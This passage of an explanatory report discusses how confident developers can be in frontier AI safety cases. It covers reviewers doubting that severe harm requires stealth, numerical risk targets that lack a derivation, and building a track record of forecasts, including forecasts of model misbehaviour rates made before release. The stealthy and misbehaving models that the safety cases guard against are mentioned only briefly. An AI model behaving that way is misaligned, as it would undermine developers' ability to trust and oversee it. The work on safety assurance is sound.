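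The reviewers also questioned the assumption that severe harm requires stealth. A faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, although nobody was hiding anything. The reviewers did not calculate a probability of their own, partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped and any numbers would have been highly subjective. They recommend that reviewers ask developers how confident they are in the main claim, or at least which parts of the argument are weakest.

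Choosing a numerical target does not solve the problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case with a target of one in 10,000. Its list of unresolved doubts includes the lack of a derivation for the target and the lack of any assessment of confidence in it.

### Building a record of forecasts

Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. If one in 20 forecasts of sunshine has turned out wrong, and the future resembles the past, we can be 95% confident in the next one. AI developers could build a similar record by stating the probability that a model will meet a specific criterion in each setting before they release it, and later publishing all the results. OpenAI's researchers did part of this for GPT-5.4. They fixed their forecasts before they looked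 at the outcomes, but they forecast rates of misbehaviour, not the probability that the model would stay within a limit.

A short track record can expose serious overconfidence. Suppose a vendor gives its models a 95% chance of success at each of 20 hospitals, but the true chance is 80%. If the results are independent, the vendor has a 93% chance of seeing at least two failures. Twenty forecasts for the same release would be less informative, because one mistake in the simulation could affect all of them. A claim of 99.9% confidence would take far longer to check, because supporting it at the 95% confidence level would require about 3,000 independent successes in a row.
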